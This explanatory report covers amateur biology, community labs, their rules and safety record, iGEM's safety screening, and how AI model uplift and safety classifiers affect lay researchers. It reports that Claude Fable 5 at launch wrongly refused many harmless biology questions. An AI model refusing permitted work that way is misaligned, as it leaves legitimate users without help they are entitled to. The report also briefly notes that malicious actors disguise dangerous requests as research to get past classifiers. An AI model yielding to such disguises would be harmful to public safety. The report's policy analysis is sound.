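# Amateur biology and AI: weighing the benefits of lay research against the risk of misuse

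## Who amateur biologists are and why AI help for them is disputed

Amateur biology is biology that people do outside universities, companies and government laboratories. It ranges from experiments in garages and kitchens to evening classes in shared laboratories and patients' research into their own illnesses. Its participants have never settled on a name for it. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists "biohacking", "community biology" and "participant-led research" among the terms in use. Amateurs can now get technical help at any hour from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run these models withhold some of this help because the same knowledge could be useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

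The distinction between amateur and professional biologists began to form in the 19th century, as de Lange recounts in *Reintegrating Amateurs into Biology Research*, and hardened in the 20th, when people came to think of a research biologist as a professional in a laboratory. The do-it-yourself movement dates from the early 2000s. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) traces the idea to the first working draft of the human genome, around 2000, when journalists predicted that amateurs would explore DNA as amateur astronomers explore the sky. Early groups met in bars to do simple experiments, such as extracting DNA from strawberries. After the 2008 recession, shrinking biotech companies sold used equipment cheaply on eBay, the price of reading and writing DNA fell enough for hobbyists to afford it, and groups began to pool their money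 for community labs, which are shared laboratories open to the public and usually run by a non-profit group.

### Amateurs and novices

Amateur biologists have little in common beyond working outside institutions. Hobbyists work at home or in hackerspaces, which are shared workshops for electronics and other projects. Others join a community lab such as Genspace in New York or BioCurious in California. Students may start through iGEM, a competition in which high school and college teams engineer organisms. Some patients with diabetes modify their own medical devices. Some independent researchers are hard to distinguish from professionals. Rob Carlson, for example, who described a home-built garage lab in *Wired* in 2005, had worked closely with the first synthetic biologists and hoped to turn the garage project into a company.

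Carlson is less unusual among amateur biologists than the word "amateur" suggests. Grushkin and colleagues surveyed 359 do-it-yourself biologists in 2013 and found that 19% had a doctorate-level degree (a category that included law degrees) and 27% had a master's. Of those who said where they worked, 28% also worked in an academic, corporate or government lab. A 2021 community survey cited in *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) found that 92% of respondents had at least some college education and 76% held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences.

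These figures probably make the movement look somewhat better than it is, because people who answer a community's survey tend to belong to that community. Eireiner warns of a similar bias in interviews with 23 practitioners, which may underrepresent people working alone or at home. A degree also doesn't guarantee laboratory skill. Only 13% of the 2013 respondents had synthesized a gene in the previous two years, and Grushkin and colleagues judged that most were still learning basic biotechnology. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, reports that trained biologists tended to run the more sophisticated experiments, while members without training struggled with rudimentary ones.

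An amateur, or lay researcher, is someone doing biology outside a university, company or government lab, whatever their training. A novice is someone with little or no laboratory experience. A retired microbiologist who studies sourdough cultures in a community lab is an amateur but not a novice, while a first-year undergraduate in a university practical is a novice but not an amateur. Someone setting up their first microscope at home is both. A US government advisory board similarly defined amateur biologists by employment, without mentioning skill, as people who experiment "as an avocation rather than a vocation" (quoted in *Mapping do-it-yourself science*).

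The distinction matters because what a person gains from an AI model depends on the skills and resources they already have. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still held back by limited expertise and physical skill. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they already know so much, but a modest gain can matter more when they have specialists and advanced equipment to apply it. The review therefore recommends that evaluators report results separately for each kind of user. The best-known trials recruit novices, so their results are weak evidence about a community lab member with a biology degree, who may lack equipment and colleagues more than knowledge.

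### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

Knowledge or tools are dual use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why the AI company restricts its Claude Fable 5 model, gives two examples from ordinary medicine. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. In both cases, an outsider who saw only the middle of the project could easily mistake its purpose.

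Biosafety means preventing accidents, and biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse. The distinction is standard; *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* takes its definitions from the US health department. In a community lab that grows baker's yeast, gloves and a clean bench are biosafety measures, while a locked door and a list of keyholders are biosecurity measures.

In lay research, accidents have often been a more immediate worry than deliberate misuse. Wexler and colleagues interviewed people involved in Just One Giant Lab, an online platform where volunteers worked on COVID-19 projects in 2020. One interviewee thought that a platform open to all risked welcoming "not necessarily evil doers, but incompetent doers". Sound advice from an AI model helps incompetent people work more safely, but it also makes malicious people more competent. A policy that considers only biosecurity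 will overlook the benefit to biosafety.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as books, search engines, online forums and human teachers. If someone asks a chatbot what a raised cholesterol reading means and gets the same explanation that a health website gives, the answer is useful but provides almost no uplift. If the person struggled with the website and the chatbot explains the reading at the right level, there is some uplift, even though the information was public.

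To measure the difference AI makes, researchers need a control group that works without the AI model, usually with the internet alone. For example, half of a class might study photosynthesis with a search engine and the other half with a search engine and a chatbot, before both take the same test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this design with 153 novices in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used the same design for work on a computer and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls.

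A ratio of 4.16 is hard to interpret without the control group's score. If controls got 10 answers in 100 right, the AI group got about 42 right. If controls got only 2 right, the AI group got about 8 right and still missed more than 90.

Beneficial uplift means gains from AI on legitimate work, such as learning, health research or a safe experiment. One example, unrelated to biosecurity, is the improvement in learning reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Organisations disagree on whether the word "uplift" covers such gains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND has used it for any increase in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help to people attempting real-world harm. The same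 paper objects to the word itself because it presupposes an improvement. Access to AI can leave performance unchanged or make it worse, as when a beginner trusts a confident wrong answer.

Estimates of uplift also go out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The control condition changes too, since people who use a search engine or a forum full of AI-written answers are no longer working without AI.

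The benefits and risks of AI help both have to be measured against what users could find without it. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that risk assessments should consider what a model adds beyond existing technologies such as internet search. Anthropic uses a stricter standard, describing significant uplift to a malicious actor as capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". By the same reasoning, a refused student loses only the difference between the model's answer and the next best source, so advocates of open access overstate their case if they count the answer's whole value. That difference is small for a textbook question but may be large for a trained amateur with an unusual problem and no colleague to ask.

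### What the models can do and how companies restrict them

The strongest models of late 2026 outscore most specialists on written virology tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The score excludes questions the model refused, and the report finds no sudden jump over earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, concludes "with some uncertainty" that they could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

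Because of such findings, companies put safety classifiers around their models. These are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block or reroute those they judge risky. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, such as a question about how yeast makes bread rise, the error is called a wrongful refusal, or false positive. Anthropic deliberately let Fable 5 produce so many of these at launch that they became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's complaint that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

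When safeguards block a request, the system sometimes falls back to a less capable model. A student's question about cell division, for example, might go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5. Vetted access loosens biology safeguards for users whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked, such as a hospital team studying a new treatment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two forms, Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply and qualify. Amateurs usually have no such organisation to apply through.

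### Common small benefits and rare large harms

Most of the benefits lay people get from biology are modest and poorly recorded. *Envisioning grassroots science*, a study of do-it-yourself biology in Canada, Britain and Germany, describes Canadians who joined a community lab after finishing a science degree to get practical experience. One of them found that a graduate degree would be too great a financial strain. What they learn matters to them, but no database records it. The same is true when a chatbot helps a patient finally understand a lab report. Even real results can go unnoticed because, as Grushkin and colleagues point out, many do-it-yourself biologists do not regard journal publication as validation and would as soon post their work on a blog. With so few records, people can easily undercount these benefits, and enthusiasts can exaggerate them.

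The feared harm has hardly ever happened, so there is little evidence about it. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study from 2018, most participants rated the risk of biological misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. The only large-scale case of research-related misuse they cited was the anthrax letters of 2001. This record is only somewhat reassuring, because even a substantial risk can produce decades without an attack. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1 in 100 each year, the chance of 25 years without one would be about 78%. At 1 in 1,000 each year, it would be about 98%. A quiet 25 years is therefore consistent with either risk, though one is ten times the other. Most of those years also came before AI models were useful in biology.

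Expert opinion only partly fills the gap. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Their main fear was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors. The survey result doesn't show how much they think the risk increases. Experts have also been wrong before. In 2008, a US congressional commission predicted that the country would suffer a bioterrorist attack by 2013.

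Actual cases so far suggest that hobbyists are not the main concern. Bettelheim and Owens also describe Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of five potential instances in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company saw these as significant dual-use research with links to state actors who routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat. If state programmes are the main concern, lay users are restricted by safeguards aimed largely at someone else. But a company that waited for a case involving a novice before restricting lay users would learn of the danger late.

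Supporters of wide access argue that many people ask harmless questions, often with no teacher or specialist to turn to, and that broad blocks make things harder for all of them to hinder the very few who would misuse the help. But if even one of those few succeeded, supporters of restriction argue, the harm could outweigh all the small benefits combined, and nobody can take back help once a model has given it.

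These positions share some common ground. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to prioritize pandemic-scale harms over the smaller, more frequent accidents that traditional biosafety focuses on, because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, whereas a toxin's damage is self-limited. Yet they also hold that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, and they ask for "a scalpel rather than an ax". Such precision is difficult because a classifier has little to go on besides the text it receives, and Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. An amateur's honest question, which comes without a university address or a supervisor's name, can look much like one of these disguised requests.

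## Community biology labs: their work, rules and safety record

Do-it-yourself biologists began writing safety rules before they had many laboratories. Jason Bobe, who worked for the Harvard bioengineer George Church, and Mackenzie Cowell, then an employee of the iGEM student competition, started the message board DIYbio.org to announce meetings. According to the site's *Safety* page, they set it up "in advance of widespread activity" partly so the community could agree on good practice. Ham radio operators, amateur astronomers and rocket hobbyists had developed codes of conduct, and the founders expected amateur biologists to do the same.

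The New York group Genspace formed in 2009 and opened its laboratory in December 2010, according to DIYbiosphere's *Genspace*, an entry in an online directory of amateur groups. The lab operates at Biosafety Level 1 (BSL-1), the lowest of four levels, where people work on an open bench with well-known organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill. A year later Genspace recruited outside advisers from universities, government and industry. Kuiken reports in *DIYbio* that the advisers answer safety questions, consider whether certain projects suit a BSL-1 lab and help members keep hazardous chemicals to a minimum.

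In 2011 the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, and DIYbio.org brought together organisers from Europe and then from the United States to draft codes of ethics. Grushkin and colleagues reprint both drafts, which overlap heavily and include openness, education and peaceful purposes. The European draft adds modesty ("Know you don't know everything") and accountability, while the American one adds a line in praise of tinkering. Both include the same line on safety, "Adopt safe practices," but neither defines a safe practice or sets a penalty for ignoring one. The codes are therefore evidence of what organisers intended, but not of what members did.

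The FBI took an interest at about the same time. At multi-day conferences in 2011 and 2012, its agents and prominent amateurs briefed each other on their work and concerns. Lab organisers gained an FBI contact to call about suspicious visitors, and agents learned enough about ordinary lab work to recognise false alarms.

Estimates of the movement's size vary because people count different things. Grushkin and colleagues found at least 14 community labs in Europe and North America in 2013, plus 18 regional meeting groups. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* counted more than 50 "spaces" in the United States alone in 2017, and *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together* counts over 160 active groups worldwide. In 2026 a community directory listed 64 labs.

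### Classes, art and a few inventions

Most community labs mainly teach. In the 2013 survey, 41% of respondents called their projects educational, the most common answer. At the time, a course of 9 to 12 hours cost $150 to $300, and lab membership cost about $85 to $100 a month. Genspace trained and mentored nearly 50 students for a New York contest in which high schoolers used DNA to study local wildlife, and it lent lab space to an iGEM team. It now also runs school programmes and an artist's residency.

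Some members design equipment and other products. PCR machines, which copy DNA and are standard in biology labs, cost more than $2,000 in 2013, and amateurs designed a $600 kit version. Three Dutch amateurs won $52,000 for a handheld malaria test and founded a company to develop it. Open Insulin, which began at Counter Culture Labs in Oakland, California, is trying to develop a freely shared method for making insulin. A California group raised almost $500,000 from the public in 30 days to make a glowing plant.

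Community labs' results have fallen well short of their ambitions. *Safe-by-Design*, a 2017 paper, found no recorded breakthroughs from open laboratories. One Canadian member told Eireiner that apart from some education and some progress on equipment, "there's not too much to show for it". That is fair as a judgment of the labs' discoveries but harsh overall, since they mostly sell evening classes.

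The same survey is the best available evidence of how risky the work is. Of 305 respondents, 46% worked in a community lab, 35% in a hackerspace and 26% at home, and many used more than one place. Only 8% worked exclusively at home. About 45% had added a gene to bacteria in the previous two years, a standard classroom exercise. Only 12 of 210 people (6%) had worked with BSL-2 organisms, the level for moderate hazards. Most of those 12 had used human cells, which don't cause disease themselves but can carry human viruses. Grushkin and colleagues couldn't tell where the BSL-2 work took place. Some of it may have been done in professional labs, which more than a quarter of respondents also used.

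The survey is 13 years old, and 82% of respondents lived in the United States. It is still better evidence than Brookings' statement that most do-it-yourself biologists have little or no formal training, which both the 2013 and 2021 surveys contradict.

### How a lab decides what members may do

The Baltimore Underground Science Space (BUGSS) publishes its rules in full. *BUGSS Safety Manual* (Burkett and Wonilowicz, 2025) requires people to take a safety orientation course before working in the wet lab, the area for living things and chemicals, unless they are in a class with an instructor. Guests may enter with a trained member but may not do any lab work.

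Next, the member checks whether the organism or chemical they need is on the lab's inventory. If it isn't, they send the safety officer a request with a safety data sheet for a chemical or the exact strain for an organism, and wait for written approval. Microbes must come from a documented source such as a commercial supplier. Staff check material in when it arrives and check it out when someone removes it or uses it up.

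Members may not try to create an organism that would make people ill, genetically engineer an animal, work with blood, or work with DNA from anything on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins (the "select agents"). They may analyse saliva, but only their own, and they can't store the cells. Growing microbes collected outdoors requires special permission, because a sample that is harmless in the quantities found in nature can become dangerous once someone cultures it. For BSL-2 work, a member has to apply to the safety officer, who considers each case and helps write a procedure.

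Within those limits, BUGSS lets members make their own decisions. Burkett and Wonilowicz say they don't want to review every experiment and would rather teach people the policies and expect them to act responsibly. Genspace's directors, by contrast, evaluate each new member's project and consult outside advisers if it is beyond their own expertise. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes a safety committee at BioCurious in California that can approve, change or reject a request to use an organism that isn't on the lab's approved list. MakeHaven, a Connecticut workshop with a biology room, requires members to obey the law and its safety rules but exercises no "editorial control" over their science.

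These procedures spread from lab to lab. In 2012 BUGSS adapted its first manual from the one at BioCurious. From January 2013 amateurs could also ask professionals questions through a free website, Ask a Biosafety Expert, which ran for several years. Its volunteers included a research compliance director who oversaw an institutional biosafety committee, according to DIYbiosphere's *Ask a Biosafety Expert*. In August 2019 BUGSS hosted a three-day biosafety boot camp for community labs, which it describes in *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves*. Some rules have also loosened, and a 2019 revision of the BUGSS manual allowed some work with animals, which most community labs had ruled out in 2013.

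Online projects have no physical entrance where access can be controlled. Just One Giant Lab, a volunteer platform that grew quickly during the pandemic, set up a ten-member biosafety board in 2020 and published fifteen pages of guidance within weeks. Its participants then disagreed about whether the board should advise people or have the power to stop them.

Grushkin and colleagues argue that a community lab would be a poor choice for someone who meant harm, because directors vet members and purchases and other people are around to notice odd behaviour. They add that anyone who smuggled in a dangerous pathogen would be its most likely victim, since the lab has no equipment for handling it safely. They concede that a determined person could still learn skills there and misuse them elsewhere. Other people also may not always be there to notice, since BUGSS advises against working alone but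 doesn't forbid it.

### What the law requires

The United States has no federal law specifically for amateur biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA that has been cut and rejoined), but they bind only institutions that take NIH money for such research. A lab funded only by class fees can legally ignore them, though Genspace's advisers require members to follow them. Other laws apply regardless of funding. Anyone who wants to possess a select agent must register with the government, and in Maryland any lab that grows living cells must dispose of them as special medical waste.

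The glowing-plant project exposed a gap in US regulation, because oversight depended on how the plant was engineered. The project's founders promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The US Department of Agriculture regulates a bacterium that plant engineers often use to carry new genes, so people who received a kit containing it might have needed a permit. The seeds, however, were made with a "gene gun" that shoots DNA into cells. Grushkin and colleagues point out that backers could therefore have planted them anywhere in the country without oversight.

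The United Kingdom regulates both genetic modification and the premises where it is done. Anyone who plans to genetically modify organisms must first notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, of the premises. In practice, this rules out genetic engineering in a home kitchen, although amateurs can still examine pond water there. After notification, they may have little contact with the regulator. Most of the British practitioners Eireiner interviewed had never heard from a regulator. HSE has no direct channel to the community and relies partly on academics who study it.

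Germany also confines genetic engineering to registered laboratories, which state agencies oversee. German amateurs told Eireiner they mostly agreed with the strict rules, and several said their projects didn't need genetic modification. They objected to the cost of equipping a room to laboratory standards and to not knowing which office to call. One asked Eireiner for a contact at a ministry. Many groups avoid needing a registered laboratory by meeting in parks and pubs, organising online, and growing mushrooms.

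Not all American amateurs oppose regulation. In the 2013 survey, 75% saw no need for more government oversight at the time, but only 57% said the same about the future. Some of the rest wanted the same treatment as university labs, and others wanted the government to regulate organisms and equipment rather than people.

### Whether rules closed Britain's labs

Community biology in Britain peaked around 2016 and 2017 and then shrank. Labs or groups in Manchester and Nottingham stopped operating, and by 2022 only the community labs in Cambridge and London had notified the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of premises for genetic modification. HSE had set out its notification requirements in the years before the decline, notably in 2014, so some writers on biosecurity see the decline as a sign that even small changes in regulation can strongly affect amateurs.

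The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The scene was still growing two or three years after the 2014 regulations, and earlier British regulations had already required labs to notify their premises. The organisers Eireiner interviewed instead blamed rising rents, a shortage of grants and volunteers, and the loss of members and their fees during COVID-19. Organisers with day jobs burned out. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered messages from newcomers on the pages of what some members call "zombie spaces", groups that look active online but never reply. In Manchester, the organisers said they had moved on to opportunities outside biology.

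One British organiser said that no UK policy had been a barrier to their lab, and praised HSE's guidance as more detailed than anything in the United States. The organiser also complained that barriers to starting out were "very, very, very high", because beginners can't do genetic engineering at home as some Americans do. Both remarks can be true, since the rules may be a small burden for an established lab but still deter hobbyists who would have founded new ones. Eireiner spoke to only seven people in Britain, and mostly to people who were still involved, so the interviews probably miss those who gave up because of the paperwork.

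There is little evidence that strict rules alone emptied Britain's community labs. Germany's rules are at least as demanding as Britain's, yet Eireiner describes its amateur community as growing. In Canada, where the rules are permissive, the Montreal lab closed its physical space in 2022 and the Toronto group went quiet. Rules probably still influence what amateurs do and where they do it.

### Self-injection, contaminated kits and illegal labs

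The best-known troubles in amateur biology happened on stage and through the mail. In 2018 Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotech company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment in front of an audience. Eireiner attributes this to another biohacker, Josiah Zayner, but the news report cited is about Traywick. Zayner had publicly injected himself with a gene-editing preparation the year before, and later expressed regret. In interviews, members of Canadian community labs repeatedly brought up such stunts, unprompted, to say they wanted nothing to do with them.

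Self-experimenters mostly endanger themselves, but people may copy them. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) worry that patients could give up effective treatments in the hope of cheaper, unproven genetic ones. No university ethics board reviews what someone does to their own body at home, and a community lab's rules apply only to people who use the lab.

A contaminated kit can harm even a user who follows every instruction. In 2017 Bavarian authorities tested a mail-order gene-editing kit from a US company and found disease-causing bacteria, which belong in a BSL-2 lab, where there should have been only a harmless laboratory strain. Manufacturing checks would address such contamination. BUGSS's demand for a documented source also helps to a degree, though the documents won't list what got into a tube by accident.

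Legislators responded mainly to self-injection. A 2019 California law requires anyone selling a gene therapy kit in the state to say on the website and the package that the kit is not for self-administration. The Conversation's *From coronavirus tests to open-source insulin and beyond* wrongly describes the law as forbidding the use of gene-editing kits outside professional labs. A customer may still buy the kit and use it to edit yeast at home. The notice warns someone who has misunderstood the product, but is unlikely to deter someone like Traywick, who knew that the treatment was experimental.

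News stories about "secret biolabs" tend to confuse unlicensed laboratories with community labs. In Reedley, California, officials discovered a warehouse laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits, and in 2026 authorities found an illegal lab in a house in Las Vegas. Unlike Genspace and BUGSS, neither offered classes or membership to the public, so they don't belong in the safety record of community labs. They are still serious evidence that inspection can miss a hidden lab in the United States for some time.

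### How much a clean record can prove

Neither Grushkin and colleagues nor Eireiner describe a serious injury or a dangerous escape at a community lab, but neither set out to count accidents, and there is no central register to which all such labs must report them. Much of the reassurance also comes from people with a stake in the movement, though few others know the labs as well. Daniel Grushkin co-founded Genspace, and Kuiken helped run the Wilson Center project that supported the codes and the question service.

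If the record really is clean, though, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows roughly how high the risk could still be. Let p be the chance of a serious event in one lab in one year, and n the number of lab-years observed, where one lab open for one year is one lab-year. If the years are independent and the risk is constant, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a clean record would be even less likely at any higher value. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

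With 500 lab-years and no serious event, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6% per lab per year. The 500 is illustrative but plausible, since labs would have accumulated roughly that many lab-years if their number had risen steadily from 14 in 2013 to 64 in 2026. At a rate of 0.6%, 64 labs would have a serious event about every two and a half years. The true rate could be far lower, even close to zero, but 500 lab-years without a serious event are too few to show that.

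Under-reporting raises the upper limit further, because the empty public record limits only the rate of *reported* events, to 0.6%. If half of serious events become public, the limit on all events is 1.2%, and if one in ten does, it is 6%. A volunteer-run lab has reasons to keep quiet about an accident, since its insurance and lease may depend on its reputation. But 73% of respondents to the 2013 survey leaned towards sharing their work openly. A death or an outbreak would also be difficult to hide, so the record is more informative about disasters than about infected cuts and spills.

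The safety record of community labs can't rule out very rare disasters. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 lab-years would take 30,000 lab-years without one, far more than community labs have had. A community lab open to hobbyists in the evenings also does much less work in a year than a university lab with full-time staff, so a fair comparison of their safety would have to count hours at the bench. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

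Community labs' clean safety record is a good guide to the future only if the conditions behind it persist, and one of those conditions was that amateurs couldn't do very much. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that AI could remove some of them. If so, the labs' record from before capable AI reflects the difficulty of biology as well as the good conduct of amateurs.

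AI could also weaken the supervision that comes with learning from other people. A Canadian member told Eireiner that more gatekeeping was unnecessary because "you have to basically […] be part of the community to be successful at it". Beginners needed mentors, who noticed what they were doing. The Canadian company Amino Labs already advertises its teaching kits as a replacement for a skilled mentor. A chatbot that can troubleshoot an experiment at any hour goes further, and a beginner who gets good advice at home may never meet the person who would have asked what the experiment was for. The controls on materials would remain, at least in a lab like BUGSS, where a person has to sign for deliveries.

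### Amateurs, insiders and states

Sundaram (2021), in *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories*, argues that debates about regulating amateur biology tend to ignore how much oversight these labs already have. Sundaram asks policymakers whether something unregulated must be unsafe, and whether regulation necessarily makes practice safer. The case for treating the labs as legitimate places to do science depends on the answers. BUGSS is fairly good evidence that unregulated work can be safe, since its members work under limits that no federal law imposes. Britain gives a reason to doubt that regulation necessarily improves safety, since a lab there can notify HSE and then hardly hear from it again. But Sundaram's argument is weaker for people who avoid labs, because good rules at well-run labs are little evidence of how safely those people work.

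Institutions don't always set a higher standard than community labs. Of more than 30 Swiss academic institutes represented in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, only one reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour, while the do-it-yourself community had a code. The institutes did have strict biosafety rules, which matter more than a code. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how discussions of misuse routinely turn to outsiders and "biohackers", as though everyone in a university or government lab were legitimate by default. But the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

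By 2026 some biosecurity writers were arguing that do-it-yourself biology was a growing risk. In their view, the barriers that made amateurs harmless are all weakening at once. Community labs mix novices with trained biologists, so a patient newcomer can learn practical skills without a degree. Equipment is cheap enough for a home lab, and the Las Vegas case shows that someone can set one up illegally. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests largely voluntarily, and a US plan to strengthen that screening stalled in 2025. AI fills in the knowledge that amateurs lack. These writers worry less about a lone genius than about a growing number of people able to do something reckless.

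The point about DNA orders is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what amateurs are like. Having experienced people work alongside newcomers could raise or lower the risk, since the colleague who teaches a newcomer is also the person best placed to notice that something is wrong. The Las Vegas house is evidence about equipment, but not about what the average hobbyist can do with it.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a mathematical model to compare many weak actors, such as biohackers, with a few powerful ones, such as states, with disgruntled researchers somewhere in between. They assume that causing a biological disaster takes several independent steps and that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each. Under those assumptions, if a disaster happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak ones are far more numerous.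 As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 20% chance of completing any one step, and a single state programme has a 90% chance. With five steps, each amateur has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing them all. If all 1,000 tried, they would produce 0.32 successes on average, against 0.59 for the state. With only three steps, the amateurs would produce 8 and the state 0.73. Keeping five steps but raising the amateurs' chance at each from 20% to 30% would lift their average to about 2.4, more than seven times as many as before, because modest gains at each step multiply. This example assumes that all 1,000 amateurs are trying to cause a disaster. The real number who would try is unknown and presumably tiny.

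Readers have drawn quite different conclusions from Sandberg and Nelson's model. Montague (2023) presents them as arguing that weak actors, as a group, account for most of the danger, which is nearly the opposite of the main result in their abstract. Either conclusion can follow, depending on how many steps there are and how hard each one is. Montague also notes their caveat that one step much harder than the others could overturn the conclusion about who is most dangerous. Written advice from an AI model might barely change an amateur's chances if the hard step is practical work with living material, but it could change them a great deal if that step is planning the work or finding out why an experiment failed.

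## iGEM: how a student competition screens thousands of projects

The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition is an annual contest in which student teams engineer living things, mostly microbes, to solve a practical problem. It began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students designed DNA to make cells blink. Teams usually plan their projects in the spring, do the lab work over the summer and spend the autumn preparing a website and a talk for the Grand Jamboree, the final event, now held in Paris (Daumiller, de Ancos Jimeno and colleagues, 2025, *Meeting report*). The non-profit iGEM Foundation runs the competition and supplies teams with a kit of standard DNA parts.

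Five teams entered in 2004. By 2019 there were 353 teams with 6,375 participants, according to *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, a presentation by Bao, an iGEM staff member. The number of teams fell to 249 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and recovered to 397 in 2023, with more than 8,000 participants. For 2025, the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, gives 4,600 students from 400 teams. That is little more than half the 2023 head count from about the same number of teams, probably because it includes only the students who travelled to Paris. The November 2026 event drew over 430 teams, according to *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row* (Imtiaz, 2026).

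Undergraduates on university iGEM teams are often novices but not amateurs. High school teams are closer to amateurs, and iGEM counted 119 of them in one recent year. The competition is useful to compare with community labs because one committee applies the same written rules to hundreds of laboratories, and its members have published some of what went wrong.

### From safety form to disqualification

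Every team fills in a safety form twice a season. In 2021 the first version was due on 25 June and the final one on 1 October, so reviewers saw a plan early in the summer and an account of the work later. Students describe the project, its risks and what they are doing about them. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) encourages students to complete the form themselves instead of leaving it to an instructor.

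iGEM's *White List* (2021) sets out the organisms and DNA parts that teams may use without asking permission. It includes most microbes in Risk Group 1, the least hazardous of four classes, such as baker's yeast and the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Before handling anything else in the lab, even if it won't be part of the final design, a team must submit a short check-in form and wait for the safety committee's approval. iGEM bans whole organisms from Risk Groups 3 and 4 entirely.

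iGEM may add items to the list during a season but doesn't remove any until after the Jamboree, so a team that plans around the list in spring can rely on it all summer. High school teams have had less freedom since 2025. Under iGEM's *Judging Handbook* (2025), they have to stay within the list, which in practice rules out animals, human samples and anything that needs a BSL-2 laboratory.

Under iGEM's list, teams need approval to use any organism or part that isn't listed as acceptable, but they need approval for an activity only if it is listed as a concern. Experiments that might make a harmful microbe more harmful, for example, require a check-in. A team using an unfamiliar technique therefore doesn't need approval for it until iGEM adds it to the list.

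*iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) explains that outside professionals with an international certification in managing biological risks read the safety forms and look for hazards the students missed. Millett and Alexanian both worked on safety at iGEM. The Safety and Security Committee rules on check-ins and has the final say on safety. Canada's national biosecurity office is a long-standing member. *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2026) adds that committee members also discipline teams at the Jamboree when judges report a problem. Judges read each team's website, and iGEM posts the reviewed safety forms publicly.

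A professor or instructor has to sign the final form. In 2021 the signature was due only at the second deadline, when the summer's experiments were mostly over, so it was more a way to accept responsibility than to check the plan. iGEM needs someone local to take that responsibility. It told teams in iGEM (2016) that approving their forms only gave them permission to compete, and that it "cannot certify that your project is completely safe". Teams also have to follow the rules of their own university and country.

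Under iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2021), a team that misses a safety deadline, uses unapproved material or tests its product outside the lab risks immediate disqualification and referral to a conduct committee. Losing a year's work is a serious threat to students who want a medal, but it would mean little to someone who joined only to get access to a laboratory. iGEM also cannot fine anyone or close a lab.

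Millett and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2021 paper by Millett and Alexanian, acknowledge that many teams don't know the rules or don't follow them. iGEM therefore gives teams several chances to reveal a risk without realising it. Teams write a general description of their project, answer targeted safety questions, and keep their lab notes on the website. They can also attend workshops where organisers listen for projects that need more attention.

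### Medals for responsible work

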